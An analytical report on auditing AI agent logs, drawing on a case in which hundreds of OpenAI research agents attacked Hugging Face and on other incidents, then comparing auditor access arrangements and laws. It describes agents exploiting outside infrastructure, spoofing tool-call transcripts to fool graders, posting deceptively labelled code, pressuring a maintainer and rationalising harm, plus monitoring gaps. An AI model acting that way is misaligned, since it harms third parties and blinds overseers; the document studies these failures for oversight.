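METR's account of the main events closely matches OpenAI's report. Both place the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on July 10, the first data from production systems at about 04:40 on July 11, and the first command run there at about 16:00 that day. METR relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details, so the agreement is not fully independent. The accounts differ on how many credentials the agent found, with METR mentioning two working ones and OpenAI 14.

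### What the agents had been told and had seen

Each agent had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. An investigator can therefore rule out that the agents thought the attack was part of the task. METR found agents noting in their reasoning that it was not. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

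Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They kept looking for ways to cheat because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they got the answer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have just submitted their answers. An investigator who did not know about this belief might think the agents tried to alter transcripts to hide from OpenAI's staff. In the cases METR saw, whenever the agents gave a reason for altering transcripts, it was to fool the automated grader.

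The tasks themselves pushed agents towards the board. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

This is good evidence that dead ends mattered. But agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and an agent stuck on an impossible task tends to keep working. Without new runs, it is hard to tell whether agents joined because they were stuck or because they worked for longer.

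Once an agent found the board, its inputs included requests from other agents. METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so it could follow an assignment from one run into another. Someone who read only one transcript would see an agent suddenly attack Hugging Face but wouldn't see why, because the reason was in another agent's log.

### What the independent account added

The reports' clearest contribution was to show the scale of the attack. Before they came out, people thought that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. It also found, from a search of all the transcripts, that only three to six agents considered telling a human and none tried.

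In their reports, OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks that most were trying to learn how the grader worked, since many had already concluded that their task had no solution. Keeping answers away from agents would address the first aim, while removing impossible tasks and explaining how grading works would do more about the second.

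OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about whether agents altered the logs, the question that matters most to an auditor. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. In one test, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the transcript shows the result "SPOOFTEST".

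Perhaps OpenAI was referring to different logs, or to attempts to delete earlier entries, which METR also never saw succeed. METR had not read OpenAI's report before both came out, so neither report addresses the conflict. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, but its first search for deception missed every one of them. The later search found 96 cases but missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably higher.

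METR had no separate record of which processes ran, so it could not check these transcripts against one. The board was a partial substitute, because agents announced their successful tests to each other there.

OpenAI's report supplied information that METR could not, such as the warnings before June 26 and the events after July 13. It also used training records. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the rate at which agents probed systems outside their task rose over time, and OpenAI found cases where such behaviour had earned a reward. The July transcripts can show what reasons an agent gave, but not why OpenAI's training had produced a model that would act on them.

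### Inferring motive

METR asked its analysis agents to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
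| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose one main motive for each, about 60% got the first label and about 30% the second. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and it considers the two motives hard to tell apart because a record of an earlier attempt could reveal either a solution or how the grader worked. The table is therefore better evidence that most wanted to know about the grader than it is for any exact split.

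Even accurate labels would describe only the reasons the models wrote down. A model can write a reason that did not drive its action, or omit one that did. METR found little reasoning about evading human detection, which is only weak evidence that no agent had such an aim. The transcripts do show that an agent described a malicious code change as "Temporary CI network diagnostics", which was deceptive towards whoever read it, regardless of what the agent's reasoning contained.

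Other questions about motive concern events outside the transcript. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. They might have finished, run out of budget or been cut off. METR thinks an outside process ended the runs, because so many stopped together and none had mentioned a shared deadline. It could not confirm this because it did not examine the ends of these transcripts. A log from the system that starts and stops runs would probably show whether the attack faded because the agents abandoned it or because something switched them off.

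### Replaying the scenario

A log records what an agent did once, but replaying the run can show how often the agent does the same thing and whether changing one input changes the result. Replays require the same model and harness, so an investigator should preserve both. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. METR could not query the model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. The restriction was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented investigators from directly testing why the model had behaved as it did. Even with access, replaying an attack by 700 interacting agents would have been difficult.

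OpenAI built a new test of whether a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, using OpenAI's production harness and system prompt cut this behaviour to less than 1% of the original rate. This suggests the bare setup used for the evaluations contributed a great deal to the behaviour. The result doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt, and it may not hold once agents can recruit each other.

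Replays are especially useful when a model gives an excuse in its reasoning. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. An evaluation partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in one incident that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. We can't tell from the log whether the model would have stopped if it had accepted that the target was real.

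During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

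These replays count against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved. They are not conclusive, since the model may not have believed what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less often because their behaviour has improved, because they recognise tests better, or both.

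A small number of replays can miss a real effect. Suppose a model attacks in 20 of 50 replays with the original wording and in 19 of 50 when told the target is real. The attack rate falls by two percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 17. With 1,000 replays of each version and the same rates, the margin of error shrinks to about four points either way. An investigator who reports that a change had no effect should say how large an effect the replays could have detected.

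### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. An agent with this task could easily treat a tip form as one more form to practise on, so the choice of task is part of the cause. Someone who saw only the tip, and not the instructions, might instead suspect an attempt to mislead the police.

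Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups such cases into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail about each case as a result. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the cases against a second record. The police tip is an exception because the police had a copy.

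That copy did not speed up the discovery. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so for weeks apparently nobody looked at either record of the event. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic informed the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

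### From event to discovery

| Case | Event | Discovery or first known report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, by Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13, when it cut off access | About 2 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, by OpenAI | July 11 | July 20, when it made the connection | 9 days |
| UK AI Security Institute test | July | By August 26, when METR's report linked to the institute's incident report | 8 weeks at most |
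| False police tip, by Anthropic | July 18 | By October 7, when it told the police | 81 days at most |

The table shows that the organisation with the fullest log is not necessarily the first to notice an incident. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, while Hugging Face had only the traces the agents left in its systems. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the break-in concerned the agents' later activity inside OpenAI. The dates measure slightly different things, so the table is not a ranking.

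Reading logs afterwards can help people find and understand an incident, but it's too late to stop it. Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts to find the four incidents that Paganini describes, and by then the models had already broken into the systems.

Reading the logs does not guarantee a response either. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the right benchmark and message board, but staff let the run continue. The report adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's significance. Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), refers to these early signals.

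OpenAI now claims that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI has improved its searches for this behaviour with hindsight, so the incident is an easy test for them. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and staff who receive too many false alarms may dismiss a real one, as they might have done in June.

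The new rules for responding may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. If the staff it pages can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Agents can still do a lot in an hour. In the first three hours of the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or almost 400 an hour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks tool calls before they run, looking for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have stopped the police tip, because that agent was supposed to be using live webpages. Anthropic's decision in October to suspend live internet access in its internal evaluations is the more relevant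 safeguard for that kind of case.

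## Giving outside auditors access to logs

The terms of access limit what an outside auditor can find, however good its methods are. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it and supplied the transcripts, but OpenAI also decided which weeks METR could study. Without an invitation, an auditor usually sees only what a company publishes.

### Four ways to give access

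A company can publish its logs, send a copy to approved auditors (a gated download), run an auditor's queries on its own systems, or let auditors work inside the company.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What the company can withhold | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published logs | Whether the runs support a published score, and what the agents did | Every run it chooses not to publish | Test answers and private details may become public |
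| Gated download | The same for non-public runs, using the auditor's own tools and second records | Anything it removes from the copy | The auditor has to protect the copy |
| Queries on the company's systems | Counts, and matches between records | The underlying text, and any data the query doesn't reach | Staff have to run each query and check that the result reveals nothing private |
| Work inside the company | Which records exist, how staff use them, and leads that come up along the way | Systems outside the agreed scope, and evidence in the public report | Staff time, vetting, and room for only a few auditors |

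A critic whom the company would never approve can read its logs only if they are published. But a company could run a benchmark five times and publish only the logs of its best attempt. Those logs would be genuine and would support its score, and readers couldn't see the other four runs.

With a gated download, an auditor can repeat a search each time the rubric changes, and the company doesn't learn what the auditor is looking for. But the auditor also becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

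Letting auditors query the logs avoids creating a second copy, but a series of harmless-looking counts can reveal a private fact. Suppose a company refuses to answer questions about groups of fewer than 50 customers. An auditor asks how many of 5,000 customers mentioned an illness to the agent, and the answer is 212. The auditor then asks the same question about everyone except one named customer, and the answer is 211, which reveals that this customer mentioned an illness. The company can prevent this by reviewing queries together or by adding small random errors to the answers, though such errors would make a count of three rare incidents useless.

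An auditor also has to trust that the query ran on all the data. The auditor can test this by using the service as an ordinary customer and then checking whether those runs appear in the results. With 20 planted runs, the auditor has an 88% chance of noticing that a random tenth of the data is missing, but only an 18% chance if 1% is missing. These odds don't apply if the company removes runs because of what they contain. For example, a company that deleted only complaints would keep 20 uneventful purchases, so some of the planted runs should be complaints.

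More protective technology exists for queries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points to secure enclaves (isolated areas of a computer that process data without exposing it) and to proofs that show a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. It says these tools probably have to become more efficient on large calculations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

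Auditors inside a company can find out which records exist before they request any, and can ask an engineer what an unexplained field means. They can also test the system itself, which they couldn't do with only old transcripts. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year.

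Some reviews involve little or no access to logs. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. Reviewers can find real faults this way. For example, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, mainly because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do such research. However, a reviewer can't spot an incident in a document if the company left it out.

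### Levels of assurance and levels of access

Two papers from January 2026 try to give auditors and companies a common vocabulary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company supplies | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
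| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Zhao's proof about missing emails explains why AAL-4 is far off. AAL-4 would require a second set of records, outside the company's control, for every system that matters, and most companies have no such records.

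Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that the shop's agent never pays twice should expire when the shop installs a harness with a different retry rule. Checking for such changes automatically would require a continuous feed of some log data, such as the harness version, not just an annual visit.

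Charnock and colleagues grade what an evaluator receives, not how much a reader should trust the result. Their three levels apply to tests for dangerous abilities:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it questions and read its output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | See some internal values, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
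| AL3 | Examine and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Time can be considered a separate part of access, since evaluators may get anything from no time before a release to more than 20 working days. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

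These levels are a poor guide to log access. An evaluator with full access to a model could still have no record of what the company's agents did with it last month, and an auditor who has every transcript may not need the model. An access agreement should therefore cover logs separately and specify whether they include logs from training. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The dates support this, since OpenAI's agents posted their first message on the package server during training, two months before the break-in. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do this kind of embedded work.

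In October 2026, METR published its own proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. METR's approach to risk assessment, dated October 14, partly addresses what an evaluator may tell the public. In its later work at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

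Auditors also need enough computing capacity to read the logs, so a company can hand over every log and still obstruct an audit by setting a low rate limit. The runs behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* produced about 2.5 billion tokens. At 400 million input tokens a minute, an auditor's model could read that much text once in 6.25 minutes. At one million, a single reading would take almost 42 hours, and trying 20 versions of a rubric would take nearly 35 days.

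### What companies agreed to in 2026

The year's engagements gave evaluators progressively more access, but the rules on publication did not improve at the same pace.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

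No company had a right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved the non-public information about itself. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and withdrew. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design, including this exit option. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

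On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

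Two METR publications show how much such rights can vary in practice. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's internal report without seeing the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had far more access for this assessment and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

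The number of redactions is therefore a bad measure of a company's openness, because a company has little to redact when evaluators see little confidential material. METR learned more from the November arrangement, but its readers could check less of its reasoning.

Unwelcome findings still appeared despite the redactions. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

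*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 with four outside assessors: Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's part is the most ambitious use of logs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It is due to receive transcripts from training and evaluation, records from the run's monitoring systems, and access to saved versions of the model. It can choose its own searches within the agreed limits. This could help explain how training produces such behaviour, a question METR's Hugging Face investigation had to leave out.

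The publication terms across these engagements differ in ways that matter to a reader:

| Engagement | Power to stop publication | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies, early 2026 | None over the joint report, but each company could withdraw silently | Any non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
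| METR's review of the misalignment section, October | Full veto, unused | Any part of the review; nothing removed | The veto, the redaction right and the absence of redactions |
| METR's research assessment at Anthropic, November | None over the main conclusions | Any non-public information; most of the most informative evidence removed | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
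| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how the limits affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, first phase | None stated | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm a statement |

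The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction in the table. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can publish only what it learns about released ones. A similar rule would have kept findings about the research model in the Hugging Face attack out of a public report. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, which partly offsets the restriction inside the company but not outside it.

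Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A log makes it possible for Apollo to establish information independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored an alert, the time of the alert and the next recorded action could confirm the claim.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Transluce's description of its own pilot supports this, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

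### Privacy, trade secrets and leaked answers

An auditor who reads the logs of a shop's service agent sees messages that customers wrote for another purpose, and deleting names doesn't always hide who wrote them. A complaint about a kettle bought for the only bakery in a small village is enough to identify the writer. Staff, outside vendors and model judges may already read these conversations, so the auditor is often not the first reader, but each additional reader could leak them.

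Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, access to only the files a person needs, reading rooms on the company's premises and a record of every file an auditor opens. These measures reduce the risk considerably but can't remove it, because some questions require a person to read what the customer wrote. For example, an auditor can't tell from a count whether an agent bullied a customer into dropping a complaint.

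Privacy is a much weaker objection to sharing logs from training and evaluation runs, because the people in them are mostly invented. The pilots at OpenAI focus on these runs. A company that withholds test transcripts to protect its users' privacy should have to specify which users' information they contain.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason for secrecy in training logs, which can reveal how a company builds its tasks, what it rewards and how much computing power it uses. Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry useful knowledge from one to another.

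METR protects confidential information by limiting who can see it inside its own organisation. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers, which is a fair reply to the claim that outsiders can't keep secrets.

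Giving an outside auditor access to logs doesn't help a public reader who wants to check the auditor's reasoning. A financial auditor applies standards that other accountants know, so readers can learn a lot from a short public opinion. Such standards barely exist for AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify cleanly. She worries that talk of auditing is premature.

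METR's November assessment is a good example of her concern. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they couldn't see it. METR did publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so they at least know where the gaps are.

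Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution by organising each assessment around specific safety claims that evidence could support or refute. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear transcript could refute this claim, and an auditor might describe that transcript without revealing how the company trains its models. Supporting the claim is much harder, for the reasons Zhao gives. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors give the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that somebody besides the company's executives sees the evidence.

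Leaked test answers are a narrower problem, and companies can mostly solve it. A published transcript of a successful run contains a worked solution, even if the publisher removes the official answer. Later models may learn it in training, and agents may find it on the web, as they did with AssistantBench. Evaluators can give approved auditors the transcripts while a test is in use and publish them when they retire it. They can also publish all the transcripts for a small random sample of tasks while the test is still in use. If they publish those for 50 of 500 tasks, readers can check a tenth of the result, and the other 450 tasks remain usable. Choosing the sample after the runs finish prevents the company from taking special care with those tasks.

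### Who can call an auditor independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close personal ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from such work.

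METR answers some of this by saying that donations fund it and that it discloses any conflict it can't remove. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should ease its staff shortage. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have left that finding out.

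But evaluators can depend on a company for more than money. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, yet METR can't do this work unless companies grant it access and let it use their models, often for free. If Anthropic withdrew that access, METR could no longer assess the company, while Anthropic would mainly lose some credibility. The admissions in the *Frontier Risk Report* suggest that this imbalance affects small decisions about what to challenge and what to leave out, even among people who are trying to be impartial.

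Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that staff wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company. They also suggest standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to inspect the auditors, as happens with financial auditors in the United States. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, so some of the people proposing these controls would have to work under them. Even with these controls, a company could still end a voluntary arrangement unless a fixed-term contract or a legal duty prevented it.

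Having more auditors would also help, because a company couldn't escape scrutiny by refusing one. But a good audit takes more than access. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who stresses evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat. Repeating a test requires the same logs, so a company that gives a second team access should preserve those the first team saw.

### A worked access request

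An auditor has a better chance of getting access by asking for the least that would answer each question. These five invented requests use fields that a well-designed harness would record:

| Audit question | Log fields needed | Least intrusive access |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent copy its benchmark answers? | Full instructions, tool results, final submission and what the grader received | Published logs if the test is retired, otherwise a gated download |
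| How many passes involved a retry or a replacement model? | Run and attempt identifiers, model names, error types and stop reasons | Gated download of telemetry without any messages |
| Did the shop pay any refund twice? | Order and tool call identifiers, amounts and times, plus the payment company's ledger | A query that lists the orders with more than one payment |
| Did a person approve every external email? | Hashes of each recipient and attachment, approval identifiers, and the authorization server's own log | A query that matches the two logs and returns the emails without a match |
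| Did training reward agents for getting around restrictions? | Training transcripts, rewards, model versions and monitor alerts | Work inside the company |

Answering the last question requires the most access because nobody can list in advance every way around a restriction. An auditor has to read some runs, form an idea of what to look for and then search again, much as METR did in the Hugging Face case. Even for the narrower questions, the request should include a small random sample of complete transcripts, because a query finds only the problems its writer thought to look for.

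Each request should also specify the period and harness versions it covers, and require the company to stop deleting logs until the audit ends. The agreement should let the auditor publish a list of what the company refused to provide. Otherwise, readers may assume the auditor never asked for it.

Suppose the shop made 40,000 refunds in a quarter, and the query for double payments returns 12 orders. The auditor then requests the telemetry for those 12 runs, still without any messages. In nine of them, both payments have the same tool call identifier and a timeout separates them, so the harness repeated the request. In the other three, the identifiers differ, which means that the model called the refund tool twice. The shop has to open only those three conversations, so that the auditor can check whether the customers had returned a second item.

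## What laws and standards require

A company that voluntarily lets auditors read its logs can stop doing so. A law could require the company to keep logs and show them to someone outside, and a technical standard could define what the logs contain. For any such law or standard, an auditor can ask whether a company must keep logs, in what form and for how long, and who outside the company may see them.

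The European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and for general-purpose models, including those behind most agents. In the United States, the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill.

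Voluntary guidance comes from NIST (the US government's standards institute), the IETF (which writes technical standards for the internet) and OWASP (a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance). The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), also voluntary, sets out priorities for AI safety research and ten principles for managing agents.

| Instrument | Duty to keep agent logs | Form | Minimum period | Who outside may see them |
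|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes | Automatic records of events, with no set format | Six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | None | None | None | The Commission can demand information and appoint experts |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | None | None | None for logs | An independent auditor, where "reasonably necessary" |
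| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Only for materials that support an assessment | None | Five years for those materials | Auditors, licensed verifiers and some federal officials |
| NIST drafts | None | Templates for documenting models and datasets | None | Nobody |
| IETF draft on agent identity | For those who adopt it | Seven minimum fields, with protection against tampering | No legal minimum | Nobody by right |
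| OWASP requirements | For those who adopt them | A list of contents | No legal minimum | Nobody by right |
| Singapore Consensus | Recommended | A list of contents | None | "Authorised parties" |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance), the Act lists minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for other uses, so the developer of a recruitment agent could record one line per applicant, with the time and the recommendation, and argue that this was enough. An auditor couldn't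 tell from that line what the agent had read or which tools it had called.

Under Article 19, the provider of the system must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Each duty covers only the logs that the organisation controls. Suppose an employer runs a vendor's recruitment agent on its own servers, and the agent calls a model from a third company. The employer has to keep the harness logs, and the vendor may have none to keep. Neither article requires the model company to keep its own copies of the calls, although these could reveal an omission in the harness logs.

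Article 21 requires the provider to give a national authority access to the logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. It doesn't give an independent auditor the same right. For most high-risk uses, the provider itself assesses whether the system meets the Act's requirements, so there may be no outside assessor to ask for the logs.

None of these duties applies yet. As Kainan and Hershman explain, a July 2026 amendment set the start date at December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. Even then, the rules will leave out many agents. They probably will not cover the kettle shop's agent, because paying refunds is not one of the listed uses.

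### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider, restrict a model's sale, and evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

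The power to appoint experts resembles an older idea from Deborah Raji, who studies audits of algorithms. In 2021 she proposed that regulators should facilitate access for outside auditors. Like any auditor with a regulator's backing, the Commission's experts don't need an invitation from the company. But they work for the Commission, so an auditor with a different question has no way to get access.

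They also have access mainly to the model. The Commission could demand existing agent logs as information, but the Act doesn't require providers to keep them. Providers have to keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, but these could be a table of scores without transcripts.

The Act may also not cover logs from before a model's release. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that this exclusion covers internal runs like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It isn't clear whether an offline test becomes a real-world one when the agents escape, and the exclusion presumably wasn't written with that case in mind.

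### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits start a year later. The auditor checks compliance with the law, mainly whether the company has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

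The Senate's text of the bill gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a similar guarantee in the signed law. An auditor would have a good argument that these materials include logs. The framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company uses it internally, and a company that claims to monitor its agents for this can hardly prove it without logs.

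The Senate's provisions on frameworks, audits and incidents don't require companies to keep logs. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives at the end of the year will find about 8% of the year's logs. The company may also restrict copying and note-taking, and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor then couldn't load transcripts into its own search tools, and would depend on the company for a model judge and enough computing capacity to run it.

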